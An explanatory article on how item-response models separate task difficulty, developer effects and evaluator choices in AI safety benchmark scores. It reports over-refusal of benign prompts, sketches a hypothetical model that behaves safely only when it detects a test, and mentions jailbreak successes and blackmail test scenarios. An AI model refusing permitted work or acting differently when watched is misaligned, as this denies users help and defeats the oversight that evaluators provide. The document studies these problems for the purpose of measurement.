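# Separating task difficulty from developer choices in AI safety evaluation results

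## What a safety score mixes together

An AI safety evaluation tests how a model responds to requests that are harmful, misleading or risky to act on. An evaluator sends the model a set of prompts or tasks, and a judge (a person, a fixed rule or another language model) decides whether each response is safe. The score is the share of safe responses. Developers publish these scores with new models, and government institutes and academic groups publish their own. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists leaderboards, release decisions and marketing among the things these results drive.

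Suppose one developer's model passes 73% of a safety test and a second developer's model passes 50% of a different test. The first model may be safer, but the gap could also arise because the first test was easier, its judge was more lenient, or the first developer ran several tests and published the most flattering result.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* that a model's average score depends partly on how difficult the questions were, so comparing averages is valid only when the models faced the same questions. Giving every model the same questions is often impossible. Hospitals that test models on patient records may be unable to share those records, and security testers tend to adapt their attacks to each model, so a more robust model may well face harder attacks.

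### Items, response tables and log-odds

An item is one prompt or task in a safety test, with one scored outcome per attempt. A response table has a row for each model and a column for each item, and each cell records whether that model passed that item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built such a table from eight safety benchmarks, with up to 192 models and 5,255 items. A published score is the average of one row, or of the filled cells if the row is incomplete, so it doesn't show which items the model passed.

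Two quantities lie behind the table, and nobody observes either of them directly. The latent difficulty of an item is how hard it is to pass safely. A model's tendency is its underlying disposition to pass safety items, whatever their difficulty. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, estimates both together from the pattern of passes and failures. Its simplest form is the Rasch model, which Truong and colleagues fitted to the results of 172 language models:

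log-odds of a pass = model tendency − latent difficulty

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. A pass rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% about 1, 88% about 2 and 95% about 3. Near the top, equal steps in log-odds correspond to smaller and smaller changes in percentage points. This is reasonable because a model that goes from 95% to 98% has eliminated more than half its failures. The scale is also convenient because separate influences on the pass rate can be added together. The two developers in the example are one unit apart, and the question is how much of that difference comes from the models and how much from the tests. The two scores aren't enough to answer it because the tests have nothing in common.

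A fuller version of the equation needs two more terms. The developer effect is the part of model tendency that models from one developer share. The evaluator effect is any change in score that comes from how somebody ran or graded the test. Adding up the terms may still not be enough, because one factor's effect can depend on another, which statisticians call an interaction. For example, if agent software makes a model safer on some items and less safe on others, no single number describes its influence.

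### Hard to handle safely, hard to complete

A difficult item here is one that models tend to handle unsafely. Much of the technical literature instead uses "difficulty" to mean how much skill a task takes to complete. For example, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a cybersecurity task in which a model has to exploit a vulnerability in the code it receives to recover hidden information. In that task, the worrying outcome is that the model succeeds.

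A task can be harder in one sense and easier in the other. A model too weak to exploit the flaw does no damage, and a judge who looks only at the outcome will record a pass, even if the model tried its best to carry out the attack. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) separates capability (what a model would usually manage if it tried) from propensity (what it tends to do). A model may be able to explain how to make a bioweapon and still refrain. Model tendency is meant to be a propensity, but as the failed attack shows, it also partly reflects capability.

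Skill difficulty is itself hard to measure. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) points out that a task may look easy because it is familiar or open to shortcuts, and Gekker and colleagues note that a model may solve their cybersecurity task from memory if the task was in its training data. Similarly, training a model on a well-known public list of harmful prompts presumably makes those prompts easy for it to refuse, without guaranteeing that it will refuse the prompts on another list.

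A safety score also depends on what counts as a pass. On benchmarks of harmful requests, a pass generally means a refusal, but on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of innocent requests that look suspicious, it means an answer. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score under the first rule and zero under the second. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts at three levels of biological risk, and one model came close to refusing everything. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 94.6% of the time, more than any other model, and 91.5% of the time on the benign prompts. If refusals counted as passes, it would rank as the safest of the 19.

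### Who chose what

Three kinds of choices affect a result: what the developer builds, what the developer tests and publishes, and how the evaluator runs the test. A company that tests its own model makes all three kinds.

A developer trains the model and may also place filters around it. A refusal may therefore be the model's own words or a notice from a separate classifier that blocked the exchange. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, logged classifier blocks separately while collecting refusals from benchmarks, because nothing the user says in the conversation can change a block. Weidener and colleagues counted blocks by the moderation layer of Amazon's cloud service Bedrock as refusals, although that layer belongs to the host, which may not be the model's developer.

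Decisions about testing and publishing do not change the model itself. A developer chooses the benchmarks, the model version and the settings, and decides which results to publish. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that models are submitted selectively even to public leaderboards. If developers tend to leave out tests their models did badly on, the scores are missing not at random, meaning that whether a score is missing is related to what it would have been. Averaging the published scores then favors the developers who left out the most results.

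One of the evaluator's choices is the harness, or scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that, in its most extreme case, changing the harness alone shifted a DeepSeek model's score on the truthfulness test TruthfulQA by 47.5 percentage points. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give reasons to expect such shifts. In a questionnaire-style test, a bare model reads a few tidy sentences and often picks from a short list of answers, while the same model inside a harness searches through emails, files and chat messages and issues commands that take effect.

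The wording of a test can also change both developers' scores and the gap between them. Jordan gave nine models 60 requests for critical opinions about institutions, sometimes on their own and sometimes after the model had refused a more extreme version of the same request. When the requests came on their own, Anthropic's Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.7%. After a refusal, Opus 5 complied 65.8% of the time and Gemini 1.7%. The gap between the two models therefore grew from 4.6 percentage points to 64.1.

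A safety score also depends on how many times the model attempts each item. A model that responds safely on 90% of tries has only about a 35% chance of getting through ten independent tries without a lapse, so "passed the item" means something very different with ten attempts than with one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per model and item, while Weidener and colleagues collected five.

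Benchmarks with different items often use different judges too. Among the eight benchmarks in the Fonseca Rivera table, one harmful-request set uses string matching to detect refusals, another uses a trained classifier, and others use language models. A difference between a model's results on two of these benchmarks may therefore partly reflect judge severity, meaning how strict each judge is.

### A developer effect and its cause

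RefusalBench also reports an unusually large developer effect. After adjusting for type of task and level of risk, Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of a refusal from Anthropic's models were 21 times the odds from all the other developers' models. Every model received the same prompts, so easier items cannot explain the difference. Anthropic may train its models to be more cautious about biology, but this result does not establish that, because models from one developer have more in common than their safety training.

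A safety score also reflects the route by which the evaluator reached the model. Of the 2,223 Anthropic refusals in the main test, 99.8% carried the same reason code, a citation of safety policy, which suggests a small stock of standard refusals. On a separate set of 15 plainly harmful prompts, every Anthropic refusal was an infrastructure-level block. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to Anthropic's deployed access path, whatever mix of training and filtering it contains, and make no claim about the model weights.

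Model age also affects a safety score. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each refused about 33% of the benign prompts, but Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, so a study run one release earlier would have reported a different Anthropic effect.

Capability gets in as well, and it can push either way. A stronger model may see through a disguised request that fools a weaker one, or it may complete a harmful task that the weaker one would have fumbled. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 65.8% of the time in RefusalBench and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini 20.7%, so a table that happened to hold only one of them would give a very different picture of OpenAI. (The two differ in more than size, so this is no clean measure of capability either.)

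*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes a safety audit as an attempt to find which part of the training or alignment pipeline caused a failure. It warns that behaviour alone may not reveal this, since several different training objectives can produce the same outputs. Finding the cause of a developer effect requires changing one ingredient while holding the rest fixed, for instance by running the same weights with the filter on and off, or by testing a model before and after one stage of training. Developers can run these tests, but outsiders with API access mostly cannot.

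### Not identified, or only imprecise

Treating responses to the same prompt as related gives the 21-fold figure a 95% interval of 14.6 to 30.3. Treating responses from the same model as related gives 5.7 to 77.6, which Weidener and colleagues think better reflects the uncertainty, since the comparison rests on four Anthropic models and 14 others. Testing more models would narrow the interval, but counting refusals through the same API can't show whether the weights or a filter produced them, however many prompts the evaluator sends.

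A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data from the given design would determine it uniquely. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formal condition that different values of the quantity must always produce different distributions of observations. If two values produce the same distribution, more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes two hypothetical models. One behaves safely whenever the context looks like a test and unsafely whenever it looks like real use, while the other behaves safely half the time in both kinds of context. If an evaluator samples the two kinds equally and reports only the average, each model will score 50%, however many items the test contains. The second developer's 50% in the opening example could come from either kind of model. Reporting a separate score for each context would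 tell them apart using the same responses.

Hardy and colleagues ran into both problems in agent leaderboard data covering 54 models, 13 harnesses and nine benchmarks of task success. If a harness appears on only one benchmark, its general effect can't be separated from its effect on that benchmark. Few combinations of model, task and harness had repeat runs, so a real quirk of one combination also can't be distinguished from luck. Other quantities were identifiable but imprecisely estimated, so the data could show that harnesses matter but not precisely how much.

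A Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with prior assumptions, can return a plausible estimate of a quantity that the data barely constrain, and the software may not flag the problem. Hardy and colleagues caution that getting an estimate is no evidence that the data support it, so they check how much the estimate changes when they alter the assumptions or drop a benchmark.

Someone comparing developers needs to know whether a comparison is imprecise or unidentified, because the remedies differ. Adding test items makes an imprecise comparison more precise, at least if the problem is too few items. An unidentified comparison needs a different design, such as running both developers' models on some of the same items, or a more modest question. Whether the weights or the filter does the refusing may not matter to a company buying a complete product, but it matters to a regulator worried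 about stolen weights, because a thief would run the model without the filter.

Separating difficulty from developer choices matters more when a score helps decide whether to release a model. Gekker and colleagues want developers to agree on the level at which a capability becomes dangerous while they are still designing the evaluation. They note that an error could mean missing a danger or needlessly limiting a useful system. A developer can allow for imprecision by requiring a margin above the threshold. But a threshold in raw percentages also depends on the items, harness and judge used to produce them. The same model that scores 73% on one set of items would score 50% on items one log-odds unit harder, and the margin of error on either score doesn't account for that difference in difficulty.

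## When difficulty and developer tendency can be told apart

Suppose for now that each developer has only one model, so that the model's tendency and the developer's are the same number. The additive model then gives one equation for each filled cell of the response table:

log-odds that developer d passes item i = θ_d − β_i

Here θ_d is the developer's tendency and β_i is the item's latent difficulty. This is the Rasch model with developers as the test-takers. It assumes that if one item is two units harder than another for one developer, it is two units harder for every developer.

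Adding 5 to every tendency and every difficulty leaves each difference θ_d − β_i unchanged, along with every predicted pass rate, so no amount of data could show whether the 5 had been added. A tendency of 1.3 therefore means nothing by itself, but the difference between two developers' tendencies is meaningful. To report a number for each developer, an analyst has to choose a zero point, and this choice is called a normalization. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Noisy Incomplete Binary Matrix*, make the tendencies sum to zero. Setting one reference developer's tendency to zero would work equally well and give the same differences.

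### Chains of shared items

Whether one normalization is enough depends on which developers' models attempted which items. This can be drawn as a graph with a dot for each developer and each item, and a line between a developer and an item if one of the developer's models attempted it. The design is connected if a path along the lines joins every pair of dots. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) uses the same kind of graph for people and test questions, and assumes that who answers which question is random. Which safety tests a model takes is rarely random, but the result below does not require it to be.

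In a connected design, the log-odds in the filled cells determine every difference between developers and every difference between items. Hardy and colleagues prove this for models and harnesses, and their proof needs only a change of sign to work for developers and items:

1. Suppose two sets of tendencies and difficulties both reproduce the log-odds in every filled cell, and that the tendencies in each set sum to zero.
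2. For every developer and every item, write down how much its number changes from the first set to the second.
3. In any filled cell, tendency minus difficulty has the same value under both sets. The developer's change must therefore equal the item's change.
4. Follow the lines from dot to dot. The change is the same at both ends of every line, and in a connected design the lines reach everyone, so all the numbers change by one common amount, c.
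5. If there are n developers, the sum of their tendencies changes by n × c. But both sums are zero, so c is zero and the two sets are identical.

Now suppose the design splits into two pieces, with no filled cell joining them. Adding c to every tendency and difficulty in one piece leaves every filled cell's log-odds unchanged but changes the gap between developers in different pieces by c. Shifting all tendencies equally so that they sum to zero again doesn't undo this. Chen and colleagues prove that a connected design is both necessary and sufficient. Comparisons within a single piece are still valid.

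The link can be indirect. Chen and colleagues link two forms of a college admission test through their shared questions. They also link voting records from several years to place the US senators Marco Rubio and Judd Gregg on one scale of conservatism, although the two never served at the same time. In safety testing, an older model tested on both an old benchmark and its replacement could link the two in the same way.

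### The two-developer example

Take the two developers from the opening example. A's model scored 73% on task 1 (log-odds 1) and B's scored 50% on task 2 (log-odds 0). Treat each task as a single item that the model attempted many times. The two equations are:

θ_A − β_1 = 1
θ_B − β_2 = 0

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

(θ_A − θ_B) + (β_2 − β_1) = 1

The first bracket is the difference between the developers, and the second is the extra difficulty of task 2. The scores determine only their sum. The one-unit gap could come entirely from the developers (1 and 0) or entirely from task difficulty (0 and 1). B could also be the safer developer by one unit, if task 2 were two units harder than task 1. In the graph, A and task 1 form one piece, and B and task 2 form the other.

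One more result joins the pieces. Let A's model also attempt task 2:

| A's score on task 2 | Log-odds | Developer difference (A − B) | Extra difficulty of task 2 | B's predicted score on task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2 | 2 | −1 | 27% |
| 73% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 62% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 73% |

If A scores 73% on task 2, the whole gap is due to the developers. At 50% it is all due to difficulty, and at 62% it splits evenly between the two. At 88%, task 2 is the easier task, so the original scores understated A's lead. The comparison between developers now uses just the task 2 scores, and A's task 1 score only helps to estimate task 1's difficulty.

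The additive model has four unknowns, and one normalization reduces these to three free numbers, so it always fits three results exactly. The perfect fit is no evidence that the model is right. If A's developer had trained on the prompts in task 2, A would score too high on that task, and the excess would appear in the calculation as a general difference between the developers.

Testing the additive model requires the fourth result, B's score on task 1. Suppose A scored 62% on task 2, so that the model predicts 62% for B on task 1, but B scores 85%. Then A is 0.5 units ahead of B on task 2 and about 0.7 units behind on task 1, which is an interaction. The test is weak in small samples. With 100 independent attempts in each cell, any score for B on task 1 between roughly 42% and 80% would be compatible with the additive model at the usual 95% level.

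The link could also come from a third developer, C, whose model attempted both tasks while A's and B's models each attempted only one. The developer difference is then A's lead over C on task 1 plus C's lead over B on task 2. That sum uses four measured scores instead of two, so its standard error rises from about 0.3 to about 0.4 with 100 attempts per cell. The calculation is also valid only if developer and task effects are additive for C. If C scores one unit too high on task 2 because its developer trained on those prompts, task 2 looks easier than it is, and the estimate overstates A's safety relative to B by one unit.

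### Several models per developer

With one model each, the example can't show whether A's lead belongs to the developer or just to that model. Separating the two means splitting each model's tendency:

model tendency = developer effect + the model's own deviation

Hardy and colleagues show that a design can separate two sources of variation like these only if it contains pairs of observations that share one grouping but not the other. Observations from two models by the same developer form such a pair. If every developer has a single model, the two groupings coincide, and adding items doesn't help separate them. RefusalBench had a milder form of this problem because it included only four Anthropic models.

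The rule also applies to interactions between developers and benchmarks. An analyst needs results on at least two benchmarks to separate a developer's general effect from its effect specific to one benchmark, and needs overlapping results from several developers to judge how large these specific effects usually are.

### Connected but barely

Even in a connected design, comparisons between developers can be imprecise if too few items link them. Economists have long faced this problem, because they use the same kind of additive model to split wages into a worker's part and an employer's part, with job changes as the links. *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* (Jochmans and Weidner, 2016) shows that the precision of each estimate depends on how well the whole network is connected, as well as on how many observations a worker or firm has. The paper measures connectivity by how hard it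 is to split the network in two by removing links. A developer with results on thousands of items may still be hard to compare with others if only three of those items were given to anyone else.

One of their cases is a network of elementary schools in North Carolina, where the aim would be to estimate each teacher's contribution to test scores. The network was so weakly connected that, in a simple model, the usual standard errors were on average about 40% smaller than the real spread of the estimates. Noise in the estimates also made the teachers seem to differ more than they really did. A ranking of developers based on little overlap would presumably exaggerate their differences in the same way.

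Long chains do not always increase error this much. Chen and colleagues simulated 5,000 test-takers and 200 questions, with each test-taker answering two of four blocks of questions. The mean squared error was 0.067, almost the same as the 0.068 they got when each answer had an independent 50% chance of being missing. However, their blocks overlapped heavily, and at least 2,000 test-takers answered each question.

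Easy items make poor links, even when many developers attempt them. With 100 attempts, the standard error of a log-odds is 0.2 at a pass rate of 50% but about 1.0 at 99%. A model that passes every item has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate of its tendency, because a higher value always improves the fit. Chen and colleagues point out that the same happens to an item that every model passes or every model fails. In safety tests, many models refuse nearly every plainly harmful request, so these items may formally connect the design but contribute almost nothing to the comparison.

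Adding developers doesn't necessarily help either, because each one adds another unknown to estimate. If the number of items stays fixed and each test-taker attempts each item once, the standard maximum-likelihood estimates remain biased however many test-takers are added. Chen and colleagues require the numbers of items and test-takers to both grow for their estimates to converge to the true values.

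A common remedy for thin overlap is to shrink the estimates toward zero. *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression* (2026) studies this for workers and firms, where most workers have only a few employers. The ridge penalty has the same effect as a normal prior centered on zero, so even in a connected design the estimates may partly reflect the prior.

### What a prior does when the link is missing

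When the design is disconnected, the prior settles the comparison by itself. Go back to the two original scores and treat their log-odds, 1 and 0, as known exactly, as if each model had made unlimited attempts. Suppose an analyst assumes beforehand that tendencies follow a bell curve with mean zero and variance τ², and that difficulties independently follow one with mean zero and variance ω². After seeing the scores, the analyst's best estimate of the developer difference is:

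τ² / (τ² + ω²)

With equal variances, the Bayesian analysis splits the gap evenly between difficulty and developer tendency. It attributes a fifth of the gap to the developers if the analyst thinks difficulties have twice the standard deviation of tendencies, and four fifths if the analyst thinks the reverse. All three analyses fit the two scores perfectly and differ only in their priors.

With both variances set to 1, the 95% interval for the developer difference runs from about −1.5 to 2.5, which at least reflects the remaining uncertainty. Further attempts at the same tasks would never narrow it. The interval is somewhat narrower than the analyst's starting one, but this can be mistaken for evidence about the developers. The scores are informative only about the sum of the difficulty and developer differences, and the analyst's prior determines how that sum is divided between them. *The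 Bayesian Way* (2025) makes the general point that data can shift beliefs about an unidentified quantity indirectly, through the identified ones, and still add nothing once the identified ones are known.

Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, discusses an HIV survey of 787 people that recorded 699 negative results, 52 positive results and 36 missing ones. If the people with missing results are like the others, the infection rate is about 6.9%. Without that assumption, the rate among the 787 could be anywhere from 6.6% to 11.2%, depending on how many of the 36 were positive. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior on the share of positives among the missing will end with the same distribution, whatever the data.

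When Gustafson compared the two analyses in this example by the standard Bayesian method, the result favored "the missing are like the others" by a factor of 3.7, even though that assumption is untestable. The factor depends on the priors and on how many results are missing, not on what the missing results would have been. Using Bayesian model comparison to choose between "the tests were equally hard" and "the tests differed" could produce a similarly large factor with just as little evidence about which is true.

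A random-effects model, which treats the developers and items as random draws from wider populations, can be more misleading still. Suppose A and B each publish results on 20 items with no overlap, A's average log-odds is one unit higher, and both variances are again 1. The model attributes 20/21 of the gap, or 0.95, to the developers, with a 95% interval of about 0.35 to 1.56. The interval excludes zero even though the developers share no items, because the model assumes that both sets of items came from the same population and that any difference in difficulty would mostly average out over 20 items. This would be a fair assumption if the items had been assigned at random. But if each developer picked its own tests, one may have picked easier ones, a possibility the model excludes by assumption. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows more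 generally that a prior can make a quantity identified in the Bayesian sense when it is unidentified in the ordinary sense.

In a disconnected design, a flat prior, which favors no value over any other, does not avoid these choices. It spreads the split of the gap evenly over an infinite range, so there is no valid probability distribution to report. *The Bayesian Way* states the general condition that the prior for the unidentified part must itself be a proper distribution.

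Stable results don't prove that a link exists either. When Hardy and colleagues removed one benchmark from their leaderboard data, they cut one harness off from the others, yet their variance estimates barely changed. It is safer to check that the graph is connected before fitting the model. *Inverse Suitability* (Carucci, 2026) does this for kitesurfing, where it separates riders' skill from the difficulty of the wind. A rider who only goes out in easy conditions will look skilled regardless of actual skill. Carucci's software checks whether riders and conditions form a connected graph, and if they don't, it uses one average curve for everybody. He has tried the method only on simulated riders, but the check would take an AI evaluator almost no effort.

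### Items with different discrimination

The additive model assumes that a given difference in tendency produces the same difference in log-odds on every item. A blatant request for a bomb recipe may separate cautious models from careless ones sharply, while an ambiguous medical question separates them only slightly. The two-parameter logistic model allows for this by giving each item a second number:

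log-odds that model m passes item j = a_j × (θ_m − b_j)

The difficulty b_j is the tendency at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, say a high difficulty means that even fairly safe models tend to respond unsafely. The discrimination a_j determines how quickly the chance of passing rises with tendency near b_j. A model whose tendency is one unit above an item's difficulty passes 62% of the time if the discrimination is 0.5, 73% if it is 1, and 88% if it is 2. If every item has the same discrimination, the formula reduces to the Rasch model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested that restriction on their eight safety benchmarks and rejected it on all of them.

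The extra flexibility makes identification harder. Doubling every tendency and every difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves all pass rates unchanged, so the unit of measurement is now arbitrary as well as the zero point. Researchers usually fix both by giving the tendencies a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Flipping the signs of all the tendencies, difficulties and discriminations also leaves the pass rates unchanged, which is one reason to require positive discriminations.

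Less obviously, two models are no longer enough to measure the gap between them. Each item they share supplies two log-odds but adds two unknowns, its difficulty and its discrimination. Whatever the size of the gap, these unknowns can be set to fit any pair of results in which the same model comes out ahead, so even a thousand shared items would show which model is ahead but not by how much. The same problem arises in a chain where each item links only two models. The design may be connected and the additive model may identify every gap, but the two-parameter model recovers only the direction of each one. Measuring the size of the gaps requires either items that at least three models attempted or a prior on the discriminations, which brings back the problem from the last section.

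The two-parameter model also allows only one kind of interaction. One developer's lead can be larger on some items than on others, but it can't turn into a deficit, because all the discriminations are positive. The model therefore can't reproduce the example where B scored 85% on task 1, in which A led on one task and trailed on the other.

An item's discrimination can still lack a finite estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain that this happens when the item divides the models perfectly, with every model above some level passing and every one below failing, because a steeper curve always fits better. They add priors to keep the estimates finite. Here the priors compensate for having too few models, which adding models could fix, whereas no number of further attempts would have helped in the disconnected example.

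### More than one kind of safety

When developers trade places from item to item, one response is to give each model several tendencies, such as one for refusing harmful requests and one for answering truthfully. Each item then has a discrimination for each of them:

log-odds = a_1 × θ_1 + a_2 × θ_2 − b

Here b sets the item's overall difficulty. Giving each model two tendencies introduces a new ambiguity, because different tendencies can predict the same pass rates. Suppose A has tendencies (2, 0) and B has (0, 2). Another analyst could describe each model by the average of its two tendencies and half the difference between them. A becomes (1, 1) and B becomes (1, −1), so they tie on the first dimension and A leads on the second. Replacing each item's two discriminations with their sum and difference keeps every predicted pass rate the same, so the response table can't show which description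 is right.

With one dimension, two restrictions fixed the zero point and the unit. Two dimensions need six restrictions, and three need twelve. Even after giving each tendency a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and making the tendencies uncorrelated, the analyst can still rotate the axes. The analyst can prevent this by declaring in advance that certain items depend on only one dimension, if there is good reason to believe it. Otherwise, the analyst has to choose the axes by a mathematical convention. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose a rotation that allows their three factors to be correlated. Requiring uncorrelated factors would change the axes and somewhat change each developer's scores on them, but not the correlations between benchmarks.

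Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, handle a similar problem when several judges compare pairs of responses. They want to separate a ranking the judges share from systematic disagreements between them, and they note that many different splits produce identical judgments. Their solution has four parts:

- They center the scores, which fixes the zero point.
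- They set the judges' average sensitivity to the shared ranking to 1, and make their disagreements average out to zero.
- They require the disagreements to be mathematically independent (orthogonal) of the shared ranking.
- They fix the axes along which judges disagree, up to a choice of sign.

The second and third of these define what "shared" and "disagreement" mean, so the data can't confirm them. Comparing developers on several dimensions requires similar definitions, and a reader can't interpret "developer A is safer on dimension 1" without knowing how the analyst defined dimension 1.

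Ignoring the extra dimensions is also risky. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a coding expert prefers a correct but terse answer, while two general judges prefer a polished answer with a fatal bug. Pooling the three judges gives the correct answer only a 31% chance of winning, and collecting more judgments makes the pooled ranking more certain without correcting it.

### Reading the difference as a cause

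Suppose the design is connected and the model fits. The developer difference is then a well-defined statistical quantity, but it need not be the effect of anything a developer did. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* defines an effect by comparing two outcomes for the same case, namely what would happen if the system were set up one way and what would happen if it were set up another. Only one of them is ever observed, so the other has to come from assumptions. For a developer difference, at least these conditions have to hold:

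1. There is a specific choice to evaluate, such as adding a filter to a particular model. "Being Anthropic" is not one.

2. Nothing else that affects safety, such as the models' age or size, differs along with that choice, unless the analysis adjusts for it.

3. Developers did not get their items because of how they would do on those particular items. It is fine for a robust model to face harder attacks, since the additive model already accounts for difficulty and tendency. The trouble starts when a tester keeps only the attacks that work on this model in particular, or a developer publishes only the shared items on which it did unexpectedly well. If A and B are equally safe, but A publishes just the items where it happens to be one unit better than usual, A will appear one unit safer.

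4. An item has to be the same item for everyone. A prompt that one developer trained on isn't, and the additive model has only one difficulty to give it. The harness matters for the same reason, and Hardy and colleagues say that their leaderboard data don't support causal claims about replacing one harness with another, even though the data are connected.

5. If the effect differs between items, the claim has to say which items it covers. An average effect over chemistry prompts may have the opposite sign from an average over privacy prompts.

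6. The judge has to measure the outcome of interest, or at least make errors that don't depend on the developer. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* gives the example of a language-model judge that favors long responses, with no unbiased human labels to check it against. If one developer's models write longer refusals, a judge like that would rate them as safer, and collecting more of its verdicts would only estimate the biased difference more precisely.

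## Published results with missing scores

Comparisons between developers often start from scores that the developers published about their own models. Each developer may have chosen the test, run it and graded it, so everything that affects the score differs at once. With γ standing for the evaluator effect, the log-odds in the opening example become:

A's score: θ_A − β_1 + γ_A = 1
B's score: θ_B − β_2 + γ_B = 0

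The one-unit gap is now the sum of the differences in tendency, in difficulty, and in how the two companies ran and graded their tests. If both companies had used the same public benchmark, the difficulties would cancel, but the difference in how they ran and graded it would remain.

Having a second party rerun the test would help, but this rarely happens. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results, covering 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark. For 98.2% of the pairings, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5%. That threshold ignores sampling error, so some of the disagreements may be due to chance. The others are hard to trace to a cause. For 180 pairings with scores from both the developer and an outsider, the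 developers disclosed none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders disclosed about a sixth of them.

Results that came only from the developer were much rarer on safety benchmarks (0.8%) than on benchmarks for agents (15.1%). But the collection draws heavily on public leaderboards and shared testing software, so it presumably misses many of the private safety tests that companies describe when they release a model.

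### Two companies test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) reported how Anthropic's Claude models did on its tests. On the same day, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, reported how OpenAI's models did on Anthropic's. Each company also included its own models for comparison, so all four cells of the developer-by-evaluator table have results:

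| | OpenAI's tests, run by OpenAI | Anthropic's tests, run by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4** | Reasoning switched on in most tests | Reasoning switched off in the main audit |
| **GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini** | Some prompts came from earlier attacks on OpenAI's models | Tool format built for Claude; some scenarios changed for o3 and o4-mini |

Without the exchange, only the top right and bottom left cells would have had results, and comparing the developers would have been as hopeless as comparing A and B. With all four cells filled, the developers can be compared within a column, where one company ran all the tests. Difficulty and evaluator effects still can't be separated, because neither company ran the other's tests. Anthropic has been releasing some of its test materials, so someone else could now run those tests.

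A company's models may also do unusually well or badly on that company's own tests. If this home effect is the same size for both companies, it cancels out:

Anthropic's lead on Anthropic's tests = true lead + home effect
Anthropic's lead on OpenAI's tests = true lead − home effect

In an invented example, Claude leads by 1 unit on Anthropic's tests and trails by 0.4 on OpenAI's. Its true lead would be the average, 0.3, and the home effect would be 0.7. This calculation requires both sets of tests to measure the same kind of safety on the same scale, but they did not. It also requires the home effect to be equal for both developers, and the two reports give reasons to doubt that.

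One of OpenAI's tests checks whether a model keeps to its operator's instructions when a user pushes against them. Human testers found the prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then gave the same prompts to Claude. Both Claude models did better than o3, which OpenAI says was expected because the prompts targeted its own models' weaknesses. The home effect was therefore probably a disadvantage for OpenAI's models on this test. Anthropic's main audit also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, because they had to call tools by writing text in a format designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of transcripts. But Anthropic also built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems. The home effect therefore seems to change direction from test to test, even within one company.

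The cells also differ in ways the additive model leaves out. Claude had its reasoning on in one column and off in the other, and in one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests it did better with reasoning off. In Anthropic's audit, a version of Claude played the user and improvised conversations from 250 starting prompts, so no two models faced quite the same items. A Claude judge then scored the conversations. Bowman and colleagues say the absolute scores are not meaningful, but that clear differences between models generally are.

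The most robust difference is between models from the same developer. OpenAI's jailbreak test disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 ways, and the disguises worked far more often on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than on o3. Anthropic's audit also found that those two models helped with misuse much more readily than o3. The gap between o3 and Claude was smaller and less stable. Claude scored slightly lower on the jailbreak test, but OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the failures and concluded that errors by the automatic grader caused most of the gap. In Anthropic's tests, o3 often matched or beat Claude, but it lost that advantage when a second auditing agent searched for weaknesses on its own. A single developer effect for OpenAI would average its strongest and weakest results and hide the difference between them.

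### Skipping the hard tests

The exchange filled every cell in its small table. Most published tables have many blanks, and how much harm these do depends on why the scores are missing. Some developers may skip the difficult tests. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) gives an example in which one system has a tendency of 2 and takes only items of difficulty 1, while another has a tendency of −0.5 and takes only items of difficulty −1.5. Each system's tendency is one unit above the difficulty of its items, so both score about 73%, although their tendencies are 2.5 units apart.

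Kang simulated this problem with invented systems whose true ranking was known. One simulation had eight security products and six kinds of attack, from port scans to attacks by a foreign state. A third of the scores were missing, and one weak product was tested only on the easy attacks. Ranking the products by average score gave a 0.81 correlation with the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. The two-parameter logistic model recovered the true ranking perfectly.

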